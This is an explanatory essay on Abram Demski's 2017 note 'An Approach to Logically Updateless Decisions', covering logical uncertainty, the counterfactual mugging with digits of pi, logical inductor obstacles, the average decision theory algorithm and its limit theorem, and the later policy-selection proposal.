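# Abram Demski's "An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions"

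## The problem: staying updateless about mathematical facts

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* is a short technical note in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Abram Demski posted it on 21 May 2017. Demski asks whether an agent that is uncertain about mathematics can keep to the policy that looked best before it learned some mathematical fact. In his answer, average decision theory, the agent treats each decision as one in a long sequence of similar decisions and follows whichever strategy has the best average payoff so far. This makes the large assumption that the agent can already work out correctly what would have happened had it followed a different strategy.

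Demski's note first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had opened this site in March 2015 for technical discussion of the problems in its research agenda (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018 and took over its posts (Habryka, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, 2018). The note is now there and on the discussion site LessWrong. Around the time of the note, Demski was finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California. Two months after the note appeared, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* named him among four new full-time researchers.

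*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's 2014 technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, treated decision theory and uncertainty about logic as separate problems. Demski's note concerns both. By the spring of 2017, MIRI's work on decision theory was shifting from agents that prove theorems about their own actions to agents that assign probabilities to them, as its *2017 Updates and Strategy* described. When MIRI asked for donations that December, it listed the note among its examples of applying the new probabilistic tools to decisions, but placed it under asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal from which Demski had distinguished his own. The note was a minor part of the year's output. MIRI later rated its 2017 progress in decision theory as "modest", three out of five, and named other results as the most significant.

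### Uncertainty about mathematics

You can know a computer's program and still be unsure what it will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to separate empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty. Your uncertainty is empirical if the input depends on a coin toss you did not see. It is logical if you know everything about the machine but have not had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Thinking longer can resolve only the logical uncertainty.

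Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian (a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability exactly and revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem) must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners, including any machine with finite computing time, do not meet this standard.

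Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the logical inductor as a partial remedy. It works like a stock market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%. A slow deductive process proves theorems one after another, and the market has to set good prices for sentences before that process reaches them. The traders are efficient strategies for buying and selling, meaning ones that a computer can run in polynomial time. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the market kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" as n grew, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling every one of these shares. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits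 better. By the same reasoning, the price of "the nth digit is even" must settle near 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. They acknowledged that it is impractical, because it wastes resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also noted that it does not make decisions. An agent that consults such a market still needs a rule for acting on the prices.

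### The mugging, with a coin and with a digit of pi

Under the usual decision rule, an agent observes, updates its beliefs and then takes the action that now looks best. An updateless agent instead uses the beliefs it held before observing anything to choose a whole policy, which maps every possible observation to an action. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* points out that the two procedures lead to the same behaviour in ordinary problems. They lead to different behaviour when someone's treatment of the agent depends on what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

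The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. To rule out easy answers, Nesov stipulates that you had no chance to bind yourself beforehand and that the offer will never be repeated.

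An agent that updates refuses to pay, while an updateless one pays. A commenter under Nesov's post argued for paying. If Omega had instead told you that you missed $10,000 because you would have refused, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. Another commenter replied with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 only to people who would refuse Omega. This does not refute updatelessness, but it shows that how well an updateless agent does depends on its prior, the beliefs it started from. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only when 4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds 10,000 × p, which means p must be below about a third.

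Later in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega now asks for $100 if the 10,000th digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and you would have paid had it been even. For an agent that has not computed the digit, the bargain has the same expected value as before, $4,950. Once the agent has computed the digit and found it even, the case for paying looks much weaker than it did with the coin. The coin could have landed heads, but the digit could not have been odd, so the $10,000 belongs to a situation that is contradictory rather than just unrealised. Demski made the point in terms of counterfactuals, arguing that an agent that reasons correctly about what would follow from paying will not conclude that the digit might then have been odd.

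There is nonetheless a strong argument that the agent should want to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a LessWrong post, describes an AI that writes a second program to face Omega in its place. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to, and its winnings go to the AI. The AI must decide only whether the program pays when asked. Deciding that it pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent willing to bet on digits will take those odds. To act consistently with its own earlier instructions, an agent must therefore still pay after it has computed the digit, even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It seems to need a "logical prior" that no calculation ever changes. The post raises the questions of what such a prior could look like and whether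 the agent could avoid needing one.

### Two obstacles for agents that use a logical inductor

When Demski wrote, the newest statement of the difficulty was *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), which Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of the logical induction paper, had posted on the same forum shortly before. *Two Major Obstacles* describes two ways the obvious design goes wrong. In that design, an agent uses the market to estimate the expected utility of each action and takes the best one.

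One problem is that nobody observes the results of actions the agent does not take. Garrabrant showed this with the 5-and-10 problem, in which the agent may take $5 or $10 and its utility is the amount it takes. The agent should learn to take the $10, but with some logical inductors it takes the $5 forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that the market cancels if their condition fails. The trader uses these to hold the expected utility of taking the $5 at its accurate value of 5 and to push the expected utility of taking the $10 below that, say to zero, so the agent takes the $5. The bets about the $10 are then canceled, so the trader loses nothing on them and can do the same in the next round. The other traders have too little money to move the price. The market still meets the definition of a logical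 inductor, because no trader can profit by betting on what would follow from something that never happens.

The trader in this example is artificial, and one reply to the post conceded that the example is a worst-case analysis, which researchers use because the dynamics of these markets are hard to follow in detail. The same discussion produced a fix for this particular case. If the market respects elementary logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved, the agent will take the ten. But this works only because the agent can prove what each action would yield. Garrabrant was concerned with agents that have too little computing power for such proofs and must generalise from experience, and an agent has no experience of an action it never takes.

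The natural fix is to make the agent try every action with some small probability ε. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent then learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of rounds. Garrabrant objected that an agent facing many different decisions may do something disastrous while exploring, and that an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose, because others may foresee only one of them. He added to the problem a large reward for being predicted to take the five, with a predictor that knows no more than the agent does. The predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore, so its prediction does not depend on which action the agent takes while exploring. The agent therefore learns that the ten always pays a little more, settles on the ten, and never collects the large reward.

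The other obstacle remains even when the predictor is very powerful. Garrabrant gave the agent a bit, b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the predictor does not have. The agent again takes $5 or $10. It also receives a large reward if b is 1 and the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. He modelled the agent and the predictor as separate logical inductors. The predictor is far stronger but learns the bits much more slowly, and he stipulated that it knows exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of b. It can also foresee when the agent will explore, so the earlier problem with exploration is gone and the remaining problem is due only to the hidden bit.

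If the large reward is 100, an agent that always takes the ten gets 10 whatever the bit is. An agent that takes the five when b is 0 and the ten when b is 1 gets 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. Garrabrant's agent nevertheless learns to take the ten almost always. When b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done when b is 0. When b is 0, the prediction gets it nothing, so taking the five just gets it less. The problem has the same structure as the mugging, with the $5 the agent gives up at b = 0 in place of Omega's $100. Garrabrant admitted that the set-up looks contrived but thought the pattern was common. For example, people with no secret may do well to be as guarded as if they had one, even though this does them some social harm, so that their behavior reveals nothing when they do have one. He added that this kind of concealment is central to poker.

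Garrabrant worried most about how the agent views itself before it learns the bit. It can already work out that it will take the ten either way, and that it would do better to commit to taking the five if b is 0. It would therefore prefer to have a different decision theory. Garrabrant called this a failure of reflective stability, since a reflectively stable agent does not want to replace its own way of deciding. He took it as a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for the hope of understanding what an agent built on it would end up doing. Demski has continued to work on reflective stability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory keep their properties over time.

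A Bayesian agent can solve this problem because its beliefs are its prior plus the evidence. It can set the evidence aside and choose the policy that does best according to its prior, which here means taking the ten only when b is 1. One cannot separate a logical inductor's beliefs in this way. Its current prices result from all the trading so far, and there is no original distribution that would yield them if one added the theorems proved since. At the end of 2017, MIRI was still looking for a variant of logical induction whose beliefs one could read as a prior plus evidence. An ordinary Bayesian prior would not help, because it is certain of every digit of pi from the start.

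Universal inductors had seemed to offer the missing prior. A universal inductor spreads its belief over every infinite assignment of true and false to sentences that respects elementary logic, rather than starting from the axioms of one mathematical theory, so an agent could in principle consult it before accepting any axioms. In one design, a deductive part produced logical facts, and a decision part used the universal inductor's expectations to choose in advance how to respond to whatever facts were produced. This design fails on the mugging because universal inductors favour simple patterns, and the digits of pi are a simple pattern in the relevant sense, since a short program generates them all. A string that agrees with pi for a long stretch and then departs from it takes a longer program to describe. A powerful universal inductor will therefore already favour the right digit, even if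 it has not identified the subject as arithmetic. The mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will output, which the inductor's uncertainty about which theory is true does not provide.

Demski set aside one of the two obstacles, the one about untaken actions, by assuming a formal system that proves logical counterfactuals. These are statements of what would have happened had a deterministic agent acted otherwise, and he asked the reader to trust the system's theorems at least as much as any intuition about them. This assumption solves the 5-and-10 problem "by decree", since if the agent concludes that taking the ten would have been worse, it would have been. Omega's request for $100 remains as hard to justify as before, because when the digit is even, the agent does not receive $10,000 in any true counterfactual. Demski asked whether an agent with sound counterfactuals could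 find another substitute for the prior that a logical inductor lacks.

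## Average decision theory: the algorithm and its theorem

Demski proposed averaging over many rounds instead. Suppose Omega plays the game repeatedly, using successive digits of pi. An agent that always pays when asked will probably earn more per round than one that always refuses, and we can see this without imagining that an even digit is odd. Average decision theory (AvDT) turns this comparison into a decision rule.

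### The definition

Demski represented a decision problem U as a computation that takes no input and returns a rational number, the agent's payoff. He wrote Eval[U] for that number. A sequence of problems U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on comes from a function that maps each natural number n to such a computation. The agent A is also a function of n, and A(n) is its choice in problem n. The problem usually contains the agent, since U_n has to work out A(n) on the way to the payoff. The agent's average utility over the first n problems is

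Ū_n = (Eval[U_1] + Eval[U_2] + … + Eval[U_n]) / n.

To judge an alternative strategy B, the agent needs the average it would have had if it had acted like B all along. Demski wrote this average as Ū^B_n and defined it as the number u for which "A := B □→ Ū_n = u" is true. Here □→ is the logical counterfactual, and A := B means that in every round A outputs what B normally would. Such statements belong to LC, a formal system that Demski assumed exists. He hoped that LC could define :=, and he assumed that every Ū^B_n is computable.

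The agent also has a finite list of strategies and an accuracy ε, a number greater than zero. In round n it does the following:

1. It works out which strategy it followed in round n − 1. Call this B_x.
2. For every strategy on the list, it computes the average that the strategy would have earned over rounds 1 to n − 1.
3. If some strategy's average is more than ε above that of B_x, it switches to that strategy and makes the choice the strategy prescribes for round n. Otherwise it stays with B_x.

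Demski did not specify a strategy for round 1, when there are no averages yet, or a way to choose among several strategies that clear the margin. His theorem holds whatever the agent does in these cases.

The averages stop at round n − 1 because U_n typically depends on A(n). An agent that needed Ū_n before choosing might have to complete a computation that includes the choice it hasn't made yet. Demski thought this might be feasible, since the agent evaluates the payoff only under the assumption that it acts like B. But he left out the latest round because doing so does no harm in the limit.

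### Ten rounds with the digits of pi

Suppose Omega uses the first ten decimals of pi in order. They are 1415926535, of which seven are odd and three are even. The agent has two strategies, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". Each gives the same answer whatever the digit is, so we know what it would have answered had the digit been even. Refusing earns $0 in every round. The agent starts out refusing, with ε set at $50.

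| Round | Digit | Payoff from paying if asked | Average from paying so far | Strategy the agent follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | refuse |
| 2 | 4 | −$100 | $4,950 | pay |
| 3 | 1 | $10,000 | $6,633 | pay |
| 4 | 5 | $10,000 | $7,475 | pay |
| 5 | 9 | $10,000 | $7,980 | pay |
| 6 | 2 | −$100 | $6,633 | pay |
| 7 | 6 | −$100 | $5,671 | pay |
| 8 | 5 | $10,000 | $6,213 | pay |
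| 9 | 3 | $10,000 | $6,633 | pay |
| 10 | 5 | $10,000 | $6,970 | pay |

In round 1 the agent gets nothing, because Omega foresees that it would have refused to pay. In round 2 the agent compares the averages for round 1, $10,000 for paying and $0 for refusing, and switches to paying. It never has reason to switch back. Paying in all ten rounds would have averaged (7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100) / 10 = $6,970. The agent averages $5,970 because it missed the first $10,000.

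In round 2 the agent pays $100 even if it has already worked out that the digit is 4, because its decision depends only on the averages, which don't include the current digit. AvDT resembles an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory (AsDT). Both use a finite list of strategies, a parameter ε and an infinite sequence of problems, and have guarantees only in the limit. But an AsDT agent bases its decision on the payoff that a logical inductor predicts for the current round. Once the inductor treats the digit as even, it predicts that paying will lose $100, so the agent refuses.

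One commenter suggested that averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty. Demski could see it that way, but he compared the agent to one that pretends not to know which problem in the sequence it is facing, rather than one that pretends to have forgotten some particular fact.

AsDT also tries to learn its counterfactuals by exploring, whereas AvDT takes them from LC. Demski doubted that AvDT could learn them in a similar way instead of using LC, mainly because he thought the method worked poorly for AsDT. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An AsDT agent playing against a copy of itself does not learn the counterfactual structure he wanted.

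### Does the average have a limit?

If a fraction p of the digits is odd, paying earns an average of $10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p) per round, or $4,950 when p is one half. Demski's theorem requires each strategy's average to approach a limit, so here the proportion of odd digits must also approach a limit.

Mathematicians conjecture that pi is normal, meaning that every block of k decimal digits occurs with a long-run frequency of 1 in 10^k. Trueb (2016) counted the blocks of one, two and three digits in some 22.4 trillion decimals in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, and all the frequencies were consistent with this. By August 2026 the record stood at 314 trillion decimals, but there was still no known proof, as Razeto and Rossi (2026) noted in *Can π generate itself?*. According to *On the Continued Fraction Expansion of Almost All Real Numbers* (2024), it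 is not even known whether each digit occurs infinitely often. OpenAI has since proved that pi has an irrationality exponent of 2, which Cook (2026) explained in *Irrationality exponent of π*, but this result concerns how closely fractions can approximate pi and does not give the frequencies of its digits.

The figure of $4,950 is therefore a conjecture, though a very well supported one. The agent's behaviour in this example depends on it much less than the theorem does. With ε at $50, the agent would go back to refusing only if the average from paying fell below −$50, which would require fewer than about 0.5% of the digits to be odd. After trillions of evenly balanced digits, that would take a run of even digits about a hundred times as long as all the digits before it.

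On some sequences, the agent never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues described one in which the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the parity of one very distant digit of pi decides whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. Suppose Omega chose its digits similarly, so that the digits in each block were all odd or all even. Each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together. The average payoff from paying would exceed $8,900 at the end of every block of odd digits and would drop below −$50 after three blocks of even digits in a row. If the distant digits behave like coin tosses, both happen infinitely often, and the agent switches between paying and refusing forever.

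### Independence, tail-dependence and the theorem

Demski calls a sequence of problems independent if changing the agent's choice in one problem has no effect on its payoff in any other. In symbols, if U_n = u and m ≠ n, then A(m) := a □→ U_n = u. The pi sequence is independent. Refusing in round 1 costs the agent $10,000 once, which lowers its average after n rounds by $10,000/n, an amount that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

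The theorem needs only a weaker condition, tail-dependence, under which the effect of early choices on the average shrinks to zero. Two strategies are convergent if they make the same choice in every round after some point. A sequence is tail-dependent if, whenever B and C are convergent and Ū^B_n has a limit, Ū^C_n has the same limit. This allows a payoff to depend on choices in other rounds. For example, suppose each payoff depends on the agent's ten most recent choices, including the present one. Two strategies that agree from round 100 onwards then get identical payoffs from round 109 onwards, so the effect of any earlier difference on the averages shrinks to zero. According to Demski, AsDT can handle only problems in which the best strategy is to make the same move every time, while tail-dependence allows more complicated strategies.

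Demski thought of each U_n as a separate decision problem and of the averaging as a way to get good results in the individual problems. He did not mean n to stand for time, although "rounds" is a convenient word for the problems. If one problem's payoff depends on the choice in another, the agent is in effect interacting with a separate version of itself.

The theorem concerns an AvDT agent that faces a tail-dependent sequence in which Ū^B_n has a limit for every strategy B on its list. The agent's own average then has a limit too, and for every B on the list

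lim Ū_n ≥ lim Ū^B_n − ε.

In other words, the agent ends up at most ε per round below the best strategy it could have followed.

Demski's proof starts from the fact that the averages converge. Since the list is finite, there is a round N after which every strategy's average varies by less than ε/2. Demski concludes that the agent never switches again after N, but this does not quite follow. Suppose ε is $50, the agent's current strategy averages $0, and another strategy's average moves between $40 and $60. Both averages vary by less than $25, yet the agent will switch as soon as the other average passes $50.

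This step is easy to repair because after round N the agent can never return to a strategy it has left. Suppose it did, through a cycle of k switches. At each switch, the new strategy's average exceeds the old one's by more than ε, so the k gaps add up to more than kε. The agent adopts and abandons each strategy in the cycle once, so we get the same total by taking each strategy's average when the agent adopts it, subtracting its average when the agent abandons it, and adding up the k differences. Each difference is less than ε/2, so the total is less than kε/2, which is a contradiction. Since the agent can't return to an abandoned strategy and the list of strategies is finite, it must eventually stop switching.

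From then on the agent follows a single strategy, B_x. The agent and B_x are therefore convergent, so by tail-dependence their averages have the same limit. Since the agent never leaves B_x, no other strategy's average exceeds that of B_x by more than ε after this point. The same bound holds for the limits, which proves the theorem.

The argument also needs the premise, which Demski did not mention, that if A had acted like A, it would have earned what it actually earns. Tail-dependence relates the averages the agent would have had by acting like various strategies, so it applies to the agent's actual average only if we treat A as one of those strategies and assume this premise. Any sensible theory of counterfactuals should include it, but LC is hypothetical, so anyone who builds LC must also ensure that it satisfies the premise.

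### Averages that are too hard to compute

An agent may not have time to compute even the averages up to round n − 1. Demski's solution was to have a logical inductor estimate them. In round n, the agent compares the inductor's current expected values, E_n[Ū^B_n], instead of the true averages. Demski stated that these estimates approach the same limits as the true averages, however long those take to compute, so the proof still works.

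Garrabrant and colleagues defined a logical inductor's expected value at stage n, for a quantity X between 0 and 1, as the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". They proved that the expected values of any fixed quantity converge. Demski needs more than this, because Ū^B_n is a new quantity in every round.

Demski needs a result called Expectation Coherence, which covers a sequence of quantities X_1, X_2, X_3, .... In the long run, the estimate E_n[X_n] must lie between the lowest and highest values that X_n takes in the worlds consistent with the inductor's theory. If the theory settles the value of every X_n, the lowest and highest values are the same. If those values also approach a limit, the estimates must approach it too.

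Applying this result to AvDT requires payoffs between 0 and 1. In the mugging, adding $100 to each payoff and dividing by $10,100 achieves this, turning $4,950 into 0.5 and an ε of $50 into about 0.005. The inductor's theory must determine the counterfactual averages, so it must be LC or a theory that includes LC. It must also be possible to write down a description of the nth average efficiently, though computing its value may take far longer. The result does not limit how long the estimates take to become accurate.

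### Where the guarantee fails

Demski acknowledged that the agent's behaviour "breaks down quickly" when the theorem's conditions do not hold. If even one early choice has permanent effects, the agent ignores them when it chooses. Suppose the agent picks red or blue in each round. If it picks red in round 1, it gets $100 in every round, whatever it does later. If it picks blue in round 1, it gets nothing that round, and afterwards each red costs it $10 and each blue costs nothing. Its list contains "always red" and "always blue", and it happens to start with blue.

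In round 2 the agent finds that "always red" would have averaged $100 and "always blue" $0. It switches to red and loses $10 in every round from then on, which is worse than either strategy on its list would have done. It never corrects the mistake, since its averages are accurate (it would be getting $100 a round if it had picked red from the start) and don't include its actual losses. The sequence is not tail-dependent, because "always red" and "blue once, then red" agree from round 2 onwards but have limits of $100 and −$10.

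Even when the theorem applies, the agent may lose almost ε every round forever. If ε is $50, it can stay with a strategy that earns $49 a round less than another on its list. Demski noted that ε could be zero if one knew a single strategy was best, because two strategies can keep overtaking each other only if their averages have the same limit.

Without that knowledge, setting ε to zero can make the agent do badly. For example, an agent might pick left or right in each round and win $1 if it picks the winning side. The winning sides are left, right, right, left, left, right, right, and so on in pairs. "Always left" and "always right" both average 50 cents in the long run. An agent that starts with right and has an ε of zero switches whenever the other side takes the lead, and it picks the losing side every round. With any positive ε, it eventually stops switching because the gap between the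 two averages is never more than 1/n, and its own average approaches 50 cents. Letting ε shrink over time does not solve the problem in general. For any schedule fixed in advance, there is a sequence in which the averages converge so slowly that the agent keeps switching and does worse than either strategy.

Demski thought AvDT's appeal would depend partly on whether one could remove ε and the restriction to a finite list of strategies, and he was sceptical that either was possible. The proof needs a finite list both to find the round N and to show that the switching ends. With an infinite list, there may always be some strategy that has a perfect record and is about to fail. Suppose the list includes, for every k, a strategy that earns $1 in each of the first k rounds and nothing afterwards, as well as a strategy that earns 50 cents in every round. The agent begins with the k = 1 strategy,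 uses an ε of 10 cents and, whenever it switches, takes the lowest-numbered strategy with the best average. If it switches in round n, it takes the strategy with k = n − 1, which earns nothing from that round on. The agent wins $1 in round 1 and nothing after that, and never tries the strategy that earns 50 cents a round.

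## The choice of sequence, and policy selection as a replacement

AsDT has to learn its counterfactuals instead of taking them from LC, and how it learns them explains both its main success and its refusal to pay Omega.

### How asymptotic decision theory learns

An AsDT agent starts with a finite list of candidate environments. Each is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff, so within any one candidate there is a definite answer to what a different strategy would have earned. The agent does not know which candidate matches its real situation. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) explains, it does the following in each round:

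1. It plugs itself into every candidate and asks the logical inductor what payoff to expect. If the answer differs from the payoff that the inductor expects in reality by more than a small margin, it sets that candidate aside.
2. For each remaining candidate, it estimates what an agent that optimised for that candidate would earn there.
3. It takes the candidate with the highest estimate and follows the best strategy for it.

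The write-up calls the first step a "reality filter". The third step is deliberately optimistic. If a candidate overestimates the payoff, the agent acts on that estimate, earns less, and the filter then removes the candidate. This optimism replaces the random exploration used in other designs.

The filter also keeps AsDT from paying Omega once the inductor has learned that the digit is even. A candidate that predicted a profit from paying might lead the agent to pay for a while, but it would fail the filter as the losses came in. The original guarantee for AsDT does not cover this case, because it requires the payoff from a fixed strategy to converge to a single value, and the payoff from paying keeps jumping between $10,000 and −$100. AvDT averages these payoffs, and the average can converge.

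AsDT does solve Agent Simulates Predictor, which Demski's *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes as its main success. The problem is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Here the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the prediction before it chooses. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes now gets the agent $1,000 more. Even the weak predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. AsDT avoids this because it plugs whole strategies into the environment, including the predictor. "Always take one box" then earns $1,000,000, while "always take both" earns $1,000.

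The same feature looked like a weakness in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Demski argued that an AsDT agent would favour a candidate environment in which the other driver reacts to whatever strategy the agent plugs in. Going straight then looks best, since the other driver will learn to swerve. If the other driver is also an AsDT agent, it reasons the same way and they crash. The 2018 write-up rejected this argument because, after enough crashes, the candidate that keeps predicting a swerve fails the reality filter. But it also found that AsDT's original optimality theorem was false. In one counterexample, the agent earns 1 for matching an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. The two constant strategies tie because each earns 1, and the original tie-breaking rule mixes them equally, which earns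 only 1/2.

AvDT avoids these difficulties only by assuming that LC has solved them. For example, suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator nothing. The outcome depends on whether LC, when evaluating "A always cooperates", assumes that the copy would have cooperated too. If it does, cooperating averages $2 and defecting $1, so the agent cooperates. If LC instead holds the copy's moves fixed, defecting always looks $1 better, and both players end up defecting. Demski's theorem holds in both cases because it compares the agent only with LC's evaluations of the alternatives, so it can't be used to decide which LC to build.

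### One request, two sequences

The objection that troubled Demski most in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* would remain even with a perfect LC. AvDT judges a decision by the sequence it belongs to, and the same decision can belong to many sequences.

Suppose Omega asks for $100 over the seventh decimal of pi, which is a 6. In the sequence of all decimals, this is round 7. Paying has averaged $6,633 over the previous six rounds, so the agent pays. But the request is also round 3 in the sequence of even decimals, which begins 4, 2, 6. Omega never gives the agent money in that sequence, so paying averages −$100 and an agent with ε below $100 refuses.

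One could reply that these are different situations, since an Omega that plays only on even digits only ever takes money. Demski saw the force of this, but noted that Omega makes the same request over the same digit in both cases, and only the sequence we put it in has changed. By choosing which odd digits to include, we can make their share of the sequence anything we like. The agent will favour paying if the share is above 1 in 101 (give or take the effect of ε) and refusing if it is below.

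Demski compared the sequence to the prior in updateless decision theory, because each determines what range of possibilities the agent prepares for. No-mega shows that an updateless agent's answer to the ordinary mugging also depends on its prior. He suspected that he was uneasy partly because he was used to agents that need an arbitrary prior, but not to agents that need an arbitrary sequence of problems. As a rule of thumb, he preferred the broader sequence unless there is information against it, as one might with priors. This favours using all the digits over only the even ones, and therefore paying.

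However, the order of the problems can matter as well as the breadth of the sequence. The digits of pi can be reordered so that 300 even ones are listed for every odd one, and no digit is left out as long as both kinds keep turning up. Paying now averages ($10,000 − 300 × $100) / 301, or about −$66, so an agent with ε at $50 refuses. The two sequences contain the same problems in a different order, so neither is broader. A prior, by contrast, gives each possibility a weight that does not depend on the order in which they are listed. A "universal problem sequence", which Demski hoped for but did not expect to find, would need a justification for its order as well as every problem.

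He also considered whether an agent could do well on many sequences at once. This seemed possible to him if none was a subsequence of another, but the mugging breaks that condition, since the even digits are a subsequence of all the digits. The condition is also too weak. For example, one sequence could contain every even digit and a single odd one, and another every digit except that odd one. Neither is a subsequence of the other, but paying still averages −$100 on the first and, if half the digits of pi are odd, $4,950 on the second. The agent would therefore have to refuse requests to do well on the first sequence and pay the same requests to do well on the second.

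In the comments on the note, a reader asked whether an agent that is uncertain about logic should "un-update", working back from what it knows now to a less informed view, instead of relying on a logical prior fixed at the beginning of time. The reader thought averaging might be a way to do this, but Demski disagreed. Un-updating means returning the inductor to a stage before it learned some fact, whereas AvDT estimates its averages with the latest stage, using everything learned so far. The agent disregards only its own place in the sequence, so the choice of sequence matters a great deal, since it determines the only other places where the agent might be.

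### Does an agent need repetition anyway?

Perhaps every agent needs a sequence, which would make AvDT's dependence on one less of a flaw. Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches these questions through learning theory, argued along these lines in an August 2019 comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She thought it was a mistake to give an agent a model of the world and then ask how it should decide. A realistic agent has to learn its model, and learning normally takes a series of experiences. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards by trial and error) comes to take one box because it gets more money when it does.

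Kosoy did not claim that repetition solves the mugging. What Omega gives an agent on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and she could not see how the agent would learn this from observation. If the agent can commit in advance, it can test whether the dependence is real, and her methods then work. Demski worried that a young agent would make foolish commitments and be stuck with them. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time. She also doubted that a sophisticated agent needs to handle the mugging at all.

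Demski agreed that one should not separate decision theory from learning, but in September 2019 he objected to training an agent on many instances of each specific problem. He argued that once a system understands the rules of chess, it should be able to find good strategies by thinking, and that its thinking time should limit how well it plays, rather than the number of games it has physically played. An agent that reasons about logic can treat even a one-off game as a repeated one, by looking for analogous situations among computations and learning from those.

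Demski credited Jack Gallagher with a criterion that makes the difference precise. We may describe a decision problem as a sequence to study how well an agent learns, but the algorithm that makes a particular decision should not depend on the sequence. AvDT fails this criterion, as Gallagher had pointed out to him, because it needs the sequence to find out how often Omega pays. Whoever supplies the sequence has therefore already done the hard part. Demski accepted this criticism of his proposal and said that AvDT reduces the problem of deciding well to the problem of specifying good training sequences, which is not obviously easier and falls to the human trainers.

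Kosoy replied that without a training sequence the agent would never learn the rules of chess. Demski accepted this. He wanted the agent to learn the rules from experience and get its skill from reasoning. The two largely agree that agents need experience, but this doesn't help AvDT, because Kosoy meant experiences an agent lives through, whereas AvDT's sequence is a list of problems that somebody has to write down. Demski returned to the point in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), where he stressed that an agent must first learn that it is facing a mugging, which it can do if it has met enough similar problems before.

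### Letting an earlier stage choose the policy

By the time of these exchanges, Demski had already described a replacement for AvDT in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017), six months after the original note. The new method backs up the inductor, which he had said AvDT does not do.

For problem n, policy selection uses stage n of the inductor and a much earlier stage, f(n), where f is a function that grows without limit but more slowly than n. The logarithm of n would be an example. The agent has a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the stage-n prices as input and returns an action. It then proceeds as follows:

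1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n) and uses those early prices to estimate how much utility it would get by adopting each policy.
2. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally it explores by adopting another, in a way that the early market cannot predict.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the new prices to the policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

The agent chooses the policy π with the greatest value of E_{f(n)}[U_n | the agent adopts π] and takes the action π(P_n), where P_n denotes the stage-n prices. The early market does not need to predict the later prices, because the policy takes them as input. One possible policy is to take whichever action has the highest expected utility at stage n, so the agent can still behave like an ordinary updating agent where that works best. The list of policies grows slowly with n so that good policies eventually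 appear on it.

In the logical mugging, suppose the early market still prices "the digit is even" at 50 cents. It values a policy of paying at $4,950 and a policy of refusing at $0, so the agent adopts the policy of paying. By stage n the inductor's prices reflect that the digit is even, but the agent follows its policy and pays when asked. The 50-cent price comes from the early market's uncertainty about this one digit, so the agent does not have to average over other digits.

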